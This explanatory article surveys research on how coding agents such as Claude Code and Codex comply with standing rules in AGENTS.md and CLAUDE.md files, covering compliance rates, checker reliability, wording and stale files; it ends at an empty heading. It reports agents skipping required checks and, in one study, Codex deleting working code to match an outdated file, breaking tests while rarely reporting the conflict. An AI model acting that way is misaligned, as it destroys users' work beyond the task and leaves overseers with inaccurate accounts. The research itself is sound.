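# Why coding agents reliably obey some standing instructions and neglect others

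## What standing instructions are and how they reach a coding agent

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a large language model running in software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands until it has finished a programming task. A standing instruction, or rule for short, is one that the developer means to apply in every session, whatever the task, whereas a request such as "fix the login bug" applies only until the bug is fixed. Developers keep these rules in context files, which are text files with names like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the agent's software loads at the start of a session.

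Coding agents do not always follow written rules. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared rules from real projects with the changes agents made there, and found that for most rules, agents either always complied or never did. Explaining this pattern requires knowing what text reaches the model and what its developers trained it to do.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a program has to carry out the actions requested in that text and return the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run something, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The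 program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model replies with a message and no tool call. That reply ends the turn, so the model's own output determines when the work is finished, which matters for any rule about what to do "before you finish".

The harness is the program around the model. It supplies the prompt, tools and files, and the same model can behave differently in another harness. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the agent's loop into gathering context, acting and verifying. In its example of a failing test suite, the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant code, reads it, edits it and runs the tests again. That last run is a verification step, an action that checks the work rather than produces it. The basic loop doesn't require this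 step, so an agent can stop after making its edit.

Claude Code also saves every message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine. The full record of a session is called its trajectory. Researchers need it because the finished code doesn't show everything the agent did. For example, a correct fix looks the same whether or not the agent ran the tests.

### Six rules

Here is a short invented context file for a Python web service, the kind of thing a small team might write in ten minutes.

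```
# AGENTS.md

1. Name functions and variables in snake_case.
2. Write commit messages as type(scope): summary,
   for example fix(login): reject expired tokens.
3. Do not use the requests library. Use httpx.
4. Run the tests with `make test` before you finish.
5. Do not edit generated files (anything in generated/).
6. Ask before deleting a file.
```

Rule 1 requires lower-case words joined by underscores, as in `load_user`. A commit, in rule 2, is a saved set of changes with a message describing it. The two libraries in rule 3 both fetch data over the web, and the team has chosen one. A program writes the files that rule 5 protects, so any edit made by hand disappears the next time the program runs. These are ordinary rules, similar to the samples in OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, which include running the tests after changing JavaScript files and asking before adding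 a new production dependency.

Each rule applies only under some condition, its trigger. Writing a function triggers rule 1, and making a commit triggers rule 2. Rule 6 applies only when the agent is about to delete something, which doesn't happen in most sessions. Researchers test whether an agent kept a rule by writing a checker, a small program that examines the code or the trajectory. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) describes a benchmark with checkers for 823 mandatory project rules. Each checker first looks for the trigger and, if there is none, marks the rule as inapplicable rather than kept.

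The compliance rate is the share of triggered cases in which the agent followed the rule. Including untriggered cases can greatly inflate it. If an agent deletes files in 5 of 100 sessions and asks first in one of those 5, its compliance rate for rule 6 is 20%. Counting the other 95 sessions as obedience would raise the rate to 96%.

An agent can have a high compliance rate even if the rule had no effect. Nearly all Python programmers use snake_case, so a model that learned from their code will probably use it without being told to. The baseline rate is how often the agent does what a rule requires without being given the rule. The uplift is the compliance rate with the rule minus the baseline rate. If an agent uses snake_case 98% of the time without rule 1 and 99% with it, the uplift is one percentage point.

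Rules also differ in how burdensome they are to obey. Obeying a rule can use tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), tool calls, or time, reduce the agent's chance of finishing the task, or require it to give up finished work. Rule 1 adds almost no burden. Rule 4 requires the agent to run a command and wait, and to do much more if a test fails.

### How common such files are, and what is in them

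Context files have spread fast. Sharma (2026) reports in *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files* that the number of AGENTS.md files on GitHub grew from about 20,000 in August 2025 to 1.4 million in late November 2026. The later figure comes from GitHub's code search and excludes copied and archived projects. The earlier one comes from old snapshots of the agents.md website, which used the same search. A big project can hold dozens of these files, so a better count of projects is the number of AGENTS.md files at the top level of a repository (a project's folder on GitHub), where there can be only one. There were about 719,000 of those. The same search found 1.1 million CLAUDE.md files.

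Many of those projects are small and personal. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) looked only at popular ones. Of 22,854 recently active repositories with at least 1,000 stars, 26.3% had a top-level AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Among the 89 repositories with the most stars, the share was 59.6%.

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 context files from 1,925 repositories. Two people read a sample of 332 and labeled each file by hand with one or more of 16 types of instruction. Testing was the most common, appearing in 75.9% of the sampled files, followed by details of how to write the code (70.8%) and the architecture of the system (68.1%). Security appeared in 14.8% and performance in 14.5%. The files also tend to grow. The median edit to a CLAUDE.md added 57 words, while the median deletion for every kind of file was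 under 15 words.

A file can discuss testing without laying down any rule about it, and for that distinction Zarzycki's count is more useful, since it splits the files into 341,852 single statements. In an average repository about half of the statements (52.6%) are rules. The rest are descriptions of the project, or references such as commands and pointers. The six invented rules have plenty of company:

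- 49.7% of the repositories with a context file have a rule about verifying work before declaring it done, like rule 4.
- 77.8% prohibit something, like rules 3 and 5.
- Of the files with rules on commit messages, 36.7% require the structured header that rule 2 describes.

Most directives (74.0%) come without a reason, as do all six here. The topic figures are rough because language models did the sorting, and they agreed with Zarzycki's hand-labelled subject areas in only 43–50% of cases in a sample of 60 statements.

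In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) extracted 7,310 rules from 83 projects built with AI code editors such as Cursor, and surveyed 99 practitioners. The practitioners rated architectural constraints as highly important, yet the files consisted mainly of low-level rules on workflow and formatting. Of the respondents, 77.78% gave correcting the AI's errors as a main reason for changing their rules. If that is typical, many rules exist because an agent did the wrong thing without them, and their baseline rates, meaning how often agents do what the rules ask without being told, should be low.

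### From the file to the prompt

Codex collects its context files once, when it starts. According to OpenAI, it reads a personal file from the user's home folder, then goes from the top of the project down to the folder where the user launched it, taking at most one file per folder. It joins the files in that order and stops adding them when the total reaches a limit, by default 32 KiB, or about 33,000 characters. The combined text goes into the prompt before the user's request. Bolin explains that each item in this first prompt has a role indicating how much weight it should have, from system (the most) through developer and user to assistant (the least). The context file has the user role, the same as the typed request. Claude Code also delivers its context file, CLAUDE.md, as a user message, placed after the system prompt. The six rules are then a few lines near the start of a prompt that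 soon fills with file contents and command output.

A rule that loads automatically is in the prompt from the first step, without any action by the model. A rule in another document enters the prompt only if the model opens that document. A small difference in wording can determine which happens. If CLAUDE.md contains the line `@AGENTS.md`, Claude Code pastes in the contents of AGENTS.md. If it contains the sentence "See AGENTS.md for our rules", the model gets only that sentence and must make a tool call to read the rest. Zarzycki counted 140 repositories in which CLAUDE.md is just a short pointer to AGENTS.md, and 771 in which it contains the import line and little else.

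Some rules enter the prompt partway through a session. Claude Code, for example, loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md only when the agent reads or edits another file in that subfolder. Rules can also be lost when the prompt nears the model's size limit and the harness replaces the conversation so far with a summary. Claude Code then reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, but an instruction the user gave only in conversation may be missing from the summary. So before concluding that an agent ignored a rule, it helps to check that the rule was in the prompt at the time.

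A standing instruction may also reach one agent but not another. Sarajčić (2026), in *I don't want AGENTS.md*, objects that the shared filename leaves each harness to find, combine and interpret the files in its own way. Sarajčić has a stake in this, as the maker of a tool that avoids such files, but the complaint is accurate. Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md directly until September 2026, and by default it still does so only when it finds no CLAUDE.md for the project.

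Instruction files in the same repository can give different agents different guidance. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, give an example from Dawarich, an application for recording one's location history. Its AGENTS.md specifies Prettier for checking the layout of JavaScript code, while its CLAUDE.md specifies Biome. By default, Codex gets the first rule and Claude Code gets the second. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of matching sections from files in the same repository and found that 16.1% gave divergent guidance.

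### Nothing in the model enforces the text

Even when a rule reaches the model, no mechanism makes the model comply. A language model writes one token at a time, computing the probability of every possible next token from all the text so far. A rule in the prompt is part of that text, so it changes those probabilities. Rule 3 makes `import requests` less likely but not impossible, and no separate component checks the output against the rules. Anthropic accordingly describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance. Sharma makes the same point about AGENTS.md.

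Enforcement has to come from the harness. Claude Code has settings that deny the agent certain actions, and hooks, which are shell commands that it runs at fixed moments, such as before every commit or after each edit. A hook can block every edit in `generated/`, so rule 5 no longer depends on the model. But somebody has to write the hook, and it works only for rules whose violation a program can recognise. The model still follows the file's other rules only with some probability.

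### Where those probabilities come from

How much a line like rule 3 changes the output depends on how developers trained the model. Laboratories train their models differently, but three kinds of training matter for rule-following.

The first is learning from existing text and code. The model processes an enormous amount of text, much of it published software, and adjusts its internal numbers to get better at predicting the next token. It picks up the habits of the people who wrote the code. If nearly all the Python in that text uses snake_case, the model will tend to use it too.

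Next, the model learns to imitate demonstrations written by people or other models. Each demonstration pairs a request, perhaps with some instructions attached, with a response that follows them. This can teach the model a general habit of acting on instructions in the prompt, whereas a model fresh from the first stage might just continue the text with more instructions.

Reinforcement learning does not need anyone to show the model a correct solution. The model makes many attempts at a task, and a program or another model scores each one. Training then makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely and the behaviour in the lower-scoring ones less likely. This applies to everything the agent did during an attempt, including steps that happened to accompany success but had no effect on the score.

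A common score for coding agents is the task reward, which a model receives for completing the task, usually for passing tests it cannot see while it works. These tests run the code and check the results, so two attempts with identical code earn the same reward even if one commit message follows rule 2 and the other is just "stuff".

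## Most rules are either always kept or never kept

Voria and colleagues found that coding agents keep most rules either always or never. They checked 2,053 rules from real projects against commits that agents had made there. Agents kept 54.4% of the rules in every commit where the rule applied, 37.3% in none, and only 8.3% in some. A rule in the prompt only shifts probabilities, so one might have expected agents to keep most rules some of the time. The result depends on a long chain of automated steps, some of which could themselves push a rule's measured compliance rate towards 0% or 100%.

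### Collecting rules and commits

Voria and colleagues took the context files from the collection that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues had built, and the commits from AIDev, a dataset of agent-written changes on GitHub. Li, Zhang and Hassan assembled AIDev by searching for the traces that agents leave (*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, 2025). Codex, for example, works on branches (separate lines of development) whose names begin with `codex/`, and Claude Code credits Claude as a co-author. Voria and colleagues used commits from three agents, Codex, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot, and kept only those whose authorship was clearest. This left 6,541 commits in 268 repositories. Most were small, and the median commit changed a single file.

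Developers keep editing their context files, so a rule in the latest version may not have existed when the agent made a given commit. The researchers therefore treated each of the 621 distinct file versions as a separate unit and linked every commit to the version in force at the time. This establishes that the rule was in the repository, but not that it reached the model, because AIDev does not contain the content of the agents' sessions, as *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) points out.

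A small language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, then extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the 621 versions and judged each by three criteria. An explicit instruction is one that the file states directly, instead of leaving the reader to infer it from an example. An actionable one names something concrete that an agent can do. An observable one leaves evidence in the agent's output, so that somebody could tell from the commit whether the agent complied. The number of rules shrank at every stage:

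| Stage | Rules left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate instructions | 14,902 | |
| Explicit | 10,324 | 69.3% |
| Also actionable | 8,726 | 84.5% |
| Also observable | 6,552 | 75.1% |
| Turned into an accepted checker | 4,123 | 62.9% |
| Met at least one applicable commit | 2,053 | 49.8% |

One of the researchers reviewed the model's work on 84 of the versions. The model had found nearly every instruction, but it misjudged observability in 15% of cases, mostly by accepting rules that can't be checked against any commit. Of the instructions that remained after this review, 27.7% met all three criteria, compared with 44.0% in the full set. The count of 6,552 observable rules is therefore probably too high, and some of the later checkers must have tested something other than their rule.

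### Why "run the linter" drops out

A linter is a program that flags style errors and likely mistakes in code. "Run the linter" is explicit and actionable, but Voria and colleagues had to exclude it because the finished files don't show whether the agent ran one. An agent may write clean code without running a linter, or run one and ignore the errors it flags.

A commit is enough to judge three of the six invented rules from the previous section, those on snake_case names, the format of the commit message, and the use of `requests`. It can't show whether the agent ran `make test` before finishing or asked before deleting a file. The rule against editing generated files is a borderline case, because a commit shows that a file in `generated/` changed but not whether the agent edited it directly or properly reran the generator.

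This filter affected rules about commands most. Rules on building and running the software made up 8.8% of the explicit and actionable instructions but only 2.9% of the observable ones. Testing rules made up 14.1% of both, but those that remained had to concern what the commit contains, such as how the agent wrote or named its tests. The study's compliance figure for testing therefore does not show whether agents run tests when told to.

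The excluded rules can account for many of the violations. The benchmark in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* records whole sessions, and only 73 of its 823 rules need the trajectory to be judged. Yet among runs that solved their task, 50.3% of the violations appeared in the trajectory.

Other researchers have also had to look beyond the files. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied projects that require contributors to run certain checks before submitting code. It used the log of the agent's commands and counted a check as done if it had run, even if it failed. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that intercepts commands as the agent issues them, so it can catch an agent that installs packages with `npm` in a project whose rules specify `pnpm`. Voria and colleagues worked from old commits and had no record of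 the agents' commands.

### How programs judged the rules

For each observable rule, a second small model wrote ten candidate checkers and ten test cases. Each test case was a pair of made-up commits, one that obeyed the rule and one that broke it. The researchers ran every checker on every case. They accepted a checker if it met two conditions:

- It gave the right answers on at least two of the ten cases.
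- Another of the ten checkers passed at least 60% of the cases that it had passed.

The second condition guards against a program that succeeds by luck. The researchers first wanted checkers to agree exactly, but in a trial run they almost never did.

An accepted checker takes the full contents of the changed files before and after the commit, the commit message and the branch name, and returns yes or no. The researchers used file type to decide which commits a rule applied to. For example, a rule whose test cases contained Python files applied to any commit that touched a Python file. Rules about commit messages applied to every commit. About half of the rules with a checker never applied to any commit, often because they concerned files that agents seldom changed. The rest produced 18,594 pairs of a rule and a commit.

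The researchers then calculated a compliance rate for each rule and weighted all rules equally, so that a rule checked hundreds of times in one busy project would not outweigh many others.

### The two peaks

The mean compliance rate was 59.8% and the median was 100%. Agents always kept 1,116 rules, never kept 766 and sometimes kept 171, so hardly any rule had a compliance rate near the mean. Voria and colleagues conclude that a developer who checks a few rules and finds them all kept has learned little about the others.

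They also compared rules by topic, using the categories of Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues. Some real files give an idea of what the categories contain:

- **Implementation details** covers naming and coding style. One file forbids wildcard imports, which load everything in a library at once.
- **Testing** includes a rule that tests should find elements of a web page by their role and not by their styling.
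- **Development process** includes a rule to write commit messages in the imperative mood.
- **Architecture** includes a rule that business logic belongs in the folder `src/core`.

These are the results for every category with at least 40 rules:

| Category | Rules checked | Mean compliance | Median compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% | 100% |
| Build | 48 | 67.5% | 100% |
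| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% | 100% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% | 100% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% | 100% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% | 0% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% | 0% |

Half of all the rules concern implementation details, so the overall result is largely a result about coding conventions.

Most of the gaps in the table are statistically weak. After correcting for many comparisons, Voria and colleagues found four significant differences between pairs of categories. Only the difference between implementation details and testing remained significant both when they limited the analysis to rules with at least three applicable commits and when they required at least five. That difference is small. In a random pair of rules, one from each category, the implementation rule is 15 percentage points more likely to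 have the higher compliance rate than the lower one.

Development process differed significantly from three other categories in the full sample, but those differences were no longer significant in the smaller samples. The category shrank from 50 rules to 14 and then to 7, while its mean fell from 34.0% to 25.0% and then to 21.4%. The gap didn't close, so the differences may have lost significance only because so few rules were left. Architecture never differed significantly from any other category, despite its low mean.

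Mean rates also differed between agents, at 66.0% for Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Copilot's lead over Claude Code held in both stricter analyses, but its lead over Codex did not, though Codex had only 117 rules in total and 22 at the strictest threshold. A median can be uninformative when rates cluster at two extremes. Codex's median, for example, was 100% although its mean was the lowest, because it always kept slightly more than half of its rules and hardly ever kept the rest.

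These figures are not a fair ranking of the agents, because each agent worked in different projects under different rules and the researchers did not adjust for that. The commits also probably come from models at least a year older than the study, since the first release of AIDev ends on June 22, 2025, and a later one ends in November 2025.

### Whether too few commits created the peaks

The most obvious objection is that many of the rates are based on very few commits. The median rule applied to three commits, and 26.3% of the rules applied to only one. A rule that applied to one commit can score only 0% or 100%, no matter how often the agent would generally follow it.

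Restricting the analysis to rules with more commits barely changed the pattern. In the full sample, 91.7% of rules were at one extreme or the other. The share was 87.3% among the 1,144 rules with at least three commits, and 86.2% among the 819 with at least five.

A shortage of commits can't by itself explain the peaks at 0% and 100%. Suppose an agent keeps a rule with probability p in each commit, independently of the others. After n commits, the rule scores 100% with probability pⁿ and 0% with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the values of p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected share of rules scoring 0% or 100% would be 2/(n + 1), which is 100% for one commit, 50% for three and 33% for five. The observed share, 86.2%, is far above the 33% expected for five commits.

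This calculation assumes that commits are independent, but commits in the same project share a code base, an agent and a checker. The checkers also examine whole files, not just the lines that the agent changed. If a file already broke a naming rule before the agent edited it, five commits to that file can produce five failures that the agent didn't cause. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, by contrast, the checkers for formatting rules examine only changed lines. Requiring five commits avoids judging a rule on a single result, but it doesn't correct an error that recurs in every commit.

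### Whether faulty checkers created them

One such error is a bad checker. One of the researchers reviewed a sample of 94 accepted checkers and judged that 67 (71.3%) correctly implemented their rule. The most common fault was treating an example in the context file as a requirement. The invented rule on commit messages, for instance, gives `fix(login): reject expired tokens` as an example. A checker that required the words `fix(login)` would fail almost every commit, and agents would appear never to keep the rule.

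Other checkers were too lenient. Of the 4,123 accepted checkers, 62.3% reported compliance when given a commit with no relevant files. Matching by file type removes the clearest of these cases but not all of them. Under that method, the rule against `requests` applies to any commit that touches a Python file. Ten commits that never fetch anything from the web would give the rule a perfect score, although the agent never had to choose between the two libraries. Counting those commits as compliance is the same mistake as counting sessions without a deletion as obedience to a rule about deleting files.

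Lenient checkers inflate the upper peak and over-strict ones inflate the lower peak, so together they could exaggerate the split. Voria and colleagues can't tell which effect is larger. If 28.7% of checkers are faulty, as in the reviewed sample, the worst case is that every faulty one produced a false 0% or 100%. Of the 819 rules with at least five commits, about 584 would then have sound checkers. These would include all 113 rules between the extremes, so 81% of the 584 would still be at an extreme.

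The size of each peak is much less certain than the existence of the split. Across all 2,053 rules, the same error rate would mean about 589 faulty checkers. If all of them were too strict and produced false zeros, only 177 of the 766 rules in the lower peak would belong there. That extreme is unlikely, since some of the faults were of other kinds, but it shows how uncertain the 37.3% figure is. The upper peak is also uncertain because a checker can implement its rule correctly and still pass commits in which the rule never came up, which the review of 94 checkers would not have counted as a fault.

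### One rule over many sessions

One controlled experiment avoids most of these problems but tests only one rule. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added a line to the end of existing context files, telling the agent to put the comment `# @tracked` directly below the first line of every Python function it added or changed. A program can check for this comment exactly, and an agent would have no reason to add it without the rule. They gave agents 86 tasks from ten repositories, ran each task three times, and left out sessions in which the agent touched no Python function.

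When the rule was a plain command, Claude Code obeyed it in 78.0% of sessions with Opus 5 and 71.6% with Sonnet 5. Rewriting it as a conditional ("If you add or modify a Python function...") lowered the rate for Opus 5 to 64.2%. Two open-weight models, running in a different harness, obeyed the plain command in only 6.7% and 1.3% of sessions.

So rates in the middle occur even with recent models and a rule that is easy to check. They don't necessarily contradict the two peaks. Tsuchida and colleagues pooled ten repositories, whereas each rate in the study of real commits belongs to one rule in one project. A pooled rate of 78% could come from an agent that always adds the comment in some projects and never in others, or from one that occasionally omits it in every project. The scoring was also strict, since a session failed if the agent missed the comment on a single function.

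Compliance with the same sentence was near the top of the scale for one agent and near the bottom for another, so whether a rule is always or never kept depends on the agent and the project as well as the rule's text. Agents almost never add the marker comment unless a rule tells them to, so its compliance rate measures the rule's effect almost directly. Voria and colleagues had no commits made without the rules for comparison, so their upper peak may include many rules that agents would have kept anyway.

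## What the file itself contributes: length, position, wording and conflict

Much of the advice on writing context files rests on a common assumption among developers that agents neglect rules because the file is too long or badly arranged. A blog post by HumanLayer recommends keeping CLAUDE.md under about 300 lines, and Anthropic has recommended putting instructions near the end of a long prompt. Earlier research gives such advice some support, because it found that models answer questions about a long text best when the relevant passage is near the beginning or the end. But finding a passage is a different task from following a rule that always applies. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) was the first study to test the advice on context files by changing one feature at a time.

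### Length, position and layout

McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two TypeScript web projects, using CLAUDE.md to tell the agent to begin every function it added or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. Tsuchida and colleagues later adapted this rule for Python. In the sessions without a context file, agents wrote 1,669 functions and never added the comment, so all the compliance in the other sessions can be attributed to the file.

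The main comparisons used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one of the projects, with at least 50 sessions for each version of the file. The last column gives the share of functions that had the comment.

| Feature | Versions | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position in a 250-line file | line 2, 63, 128, 187 or 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
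| Layout | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with AGENTS.md and two CLAUDE.md files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in AGENTS.md | absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these features had a statistically detectable effect. For length and contradiction, there is also positive evidence of no effect. McMillan calculated a Bayes factor for each, which compares how probable the data are if the feature has an effect with how probable they are if it has none. It was 0.096 for length and 0.053 for the contradicting rule, so the data are about 10 and 19 times more probable, respectively, if the feature has no effect. The values depend on how large an effect one expects beforehand, but they stayed below 0.23 under every assumption McMillan tried.

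There is no similar evidence that position or layout affects compliance. The data make differences of more than about six percentage points unlikely but can't rule out smaller ones. Compliance was highest when the rule was on the second line and lowest when it was on the last, which could be a small real effect or chance.

The result for length is also limited, because the Bayes factor applies only to a steady rise or fall in compliance as the file grows. The longest file tested had 500 lines, whereas some large repositories have files of 5,000. But within the tested range, the shortest file had the lowest compliance rate, the opposite of what one would expect from the usual advice.

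McMillan kept the rule in the main CLAUDE.md in all three layouts, and so tested the effect of adding other files around it. Moving a rule into a file that the agent must decide to open is riskier, since Yang and colleagues found that agents opened the project's policy file in only 12 of 347 unaided runs.

A context file is also only a small part of what the model reads during a long session. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the rest of the prompt grows. They studied Skills, folders of instructions that an agent can load as needed for a particular kind of work. They took rules that developers had added to real Skills and compared models' answers under the old and new versions of the Skills.

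Lengthening a Skill around an unchanged rule had no detectable effect, which agrees with McMillan. But when the Skill took up most of the text the model could read at once, the benefit of adding a rule shrank from 42 percentage points to 27. Wang and colleagues then placed the Skill inside a longer prompt that imitated a coding session, with tool descriptions and a record of the agent exploring the project. Three fifths of the rule's effect remained at about 15,000 tokens, and two fifths remained at 40,000.

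The four models in this last test were small (at most 9 billion parameters) and each answered only once, so the fractions may not apply to Claude Code. But they do suggest that cutting 100 lines from a context file will achieve little when file contents and command output fill most of the prompt.

### The task, and the fall within a session

The choice of task made a much larger difference than any change to the file. McMillan gave the agent five tasks:

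| Task | Functions per session | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Add a reusable button | 1.2 | 84.4% |
| Add an address that reports whether the service is running | 1.0 | 82.6% |
| Add a login system | 16.0 | 72.7% |
| Build an analytics dashboard | 15.0 | 71.3% |
| Restructure an existing sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1% |

The dashboard and the sidebar involved similar numbers of functions, yet their rates differ by 26.2 percentage points. The sidebar was the only task that mainly changed existing code. The two tasks also differ in many other ways, so the gap does not establish that agents neglect rules more easily when editing than when writing from scratch, and McMillan declines to generalise from one pair.

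Compliance also fell as a session went on. McMillan expressed this fall in odds, meaning the probability that the agent adds the comment divided by the probability that it doesn't. A compliance rate of 90% corresponds to odds of 9. On average, each further function multiplied the odds by 0.944. For an agent that starts at an assumed 90%, the odds after fifteen more functions are

9 × 0.944¹⁵ ≈ 3.8,

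which corresponds to a compliance rate of 3.8 / 4.8, or about 79%.

The actual decline was less steady. The login task showed no overall downward trend. On the dashboard task, each additional function multiplied the odds of compliance by 0.831, which would take the same agent from 90% to about 36%. About a third of the sessions had no omissions. In the others, the first omission typically came at the fourth function, but agents didn't abandon the rule for good and still added the comment to 55% of the functions after it.

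One explanation is that the rule loses influence as the prompt fills up, which would fit the results of Wang and colleagues. But the kind of code the agent writes also changes during a session. In the dashboard task, compliance in interface component files fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards, while compliance in page and layout files stayed high throughout. A general loss of influence should have lowered compliance in both. McMillan noticed the decline only while examining the data and treats its cause as an open question.

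### Four ways to write one rule

McMillan never varied the wording of the rule, but Tsuchida and colleagues did in the marker-comment experiment from the previous section. They tested the plain command, the conditional version beginning with "If", and two others. One justified the command by saying that an audit system uses the comment to find functions agents have touched. The other prohibited adding or modifying a function without the comment. They ran each version with four combinations of model and harness.

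| Harness and model | Command | Command with reason | Condition | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| qwen-code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| qwen-code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Wording made a significant difference for the first three combinations, and in each the conditional version did worse than both kinds of command. Giving a reason lowered compliance for Sonnet 5, raised it for gpt-oss-120b and made no detectable difference for Opus 5.

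Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a conditional rule is easier to overlook because the agent must first judge whether the condition holds. That can't be the whole explanation, because the plain command also applies only to functions that the agent adds or modifies. They also tested just one sentence of each kind, so the gap might come from the particular sentences they chose. Their result for the prohibition may not hold for other prohibitions either, because theirs uses "never" and "without" to require an action. An ordinary prohibition, such as the invented rule against the `requests` library, requires the agent to leave something out.

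A broader benchmark, *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), found no general disadvantage for conditional rules. It scored 12 models on 256 rules in realistic coding tasks. The models followed 79.7% of conditional rules and 76.0% of direct commands and prohibitions. They broke rules that forbid or cap something slightly less often (20.8%) than rules that require something (23.8%). But the rules differed in content as well as wording, and a language model judged most of the results. The benchmark therefore doesn't refute the finding of Tsuchida and colleagues, who kept the content fixed, but it does show that the effect of conditional phrasing is small enough for differences in content to hide it.

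A session passes only if every function gets the comment, so these rates are lower than they would be if each function counted separately. If an agent touches five functions and independently has a 95% chance of adding the comment to each, it passes the session 77% of the time (0.95⁵). At 92% per function, it passes 66% of the time. The 14-point gap between the command and the condition for Opus 5 could therefore come from a difference of three or four points per function.

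The effect is even larger for low scores. Under the same assumptions, gpt-oss-120b's score of 6.7% on the plain command would mean that it marked 58% of functions. The true figure may be well below that, because omissions probably cluster in some sessions, but a session rate near zero doesn't prove that the model ignored the rule. In McMillan's main experiment, agents marked about 63% of functions, but only 34% of sessions were free of omissions.

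Wording also includes how explicitly the file states an instruction. Wang and colleagues compared adding a rule to a Skill with adding a sentence that only mentioned the relevant command, path or name. On four small models, stating the rule raised compliance by 15 percentage points more than the mention did.

### Rules that contradict each other

In McMillan's test of contradiction, AGENTS.md told the agent not to put comments inside functions unless they were documentation. Agents added the marker comment just as often as before. Contradictions between rules may still be harmful, because other research shows that models can resolve them on rather arbitrary grounds.

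*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on tasks with instructions that no answer could satisfy together, such as writing field names in both snake_case and camelCase. The tests kept the wording fixed and varied the order of the instructions and how they reached the model. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed one of them followed the first, depending on the model. When the instructions were in separate messages, that share dropped to between 23% and 63%. By a keyword count, models almost never pointed out the conflict.

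McMillan's script put the line that imports AGENTS.md at the top of CLAUDE.md, so the contradicting rule probably came before the marker rule in the same message. Given the pattern that Laddha and colleagues found, agents should have followed the contradicting rule. They didn't, most likely because the contradiction was indirect. The marker rule required an exact piece of text in every function, while the contradicting rule expressed a general preference about comments, so an agent could treat the marker as an exception. McMillan accepts that a more direct contradiction might have an effect. The studies also tested different models, since Laddha and colleagues did not include Claude.

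### Files that contradict the code

A rule can also conflict with the project itself. Suppose a team replaces its print() calls with a logging library but leaves "Use print() for progress messages" in CLAUDE.md. The rule now contradicts the code it once described.

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents follow a written standard over code that contradicts it, even where the standard is the worse guide. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) summarises the figures. Agents chose the better implementation in all scored decisions when the standard agreed with the code, in 33% when there was no standard, and in none when the standard prescribed the worse practice, so an outdated file was worse than no file.

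Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, gave agents 40 small Python projects in which the existing code consistently followed one set of conventions and the context file specified another. In each project, the agent had to add a feature that required four or five choices between the two. There were 16 kinds of choice, such as how to store amounts of money. For each kind, the file and the code swapped conventions in some projects, so that a model's own preference would not favour either overall. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each completed every project twice.

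The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of 720 choices and the existing code in 4.2%. Claude Code noticed the conflict and mentioned it in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but usually followed the file anyway. One reply listed the existing modules as violating CLAUDE.md.

Codex mentioned the conflict between AGENTS.md and the existing code in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote the code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. In one project, AGENTS.md asked for plain text constants where the code used an enumeration (a fixed set of named values). Codex replaced the enumeration, which broke the tests that imported it.

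Xu and Wu then repeated the runs with one more sentence in the user's personal context file, which applies to all of that user's projects. The sentence instructed the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code conflict, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, without anyone having to find or correct the outdated lines first. Codex stopped rewriting existing modules, and every run passed its tests, up from 89.4% before.

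### The ranking of instruction sources

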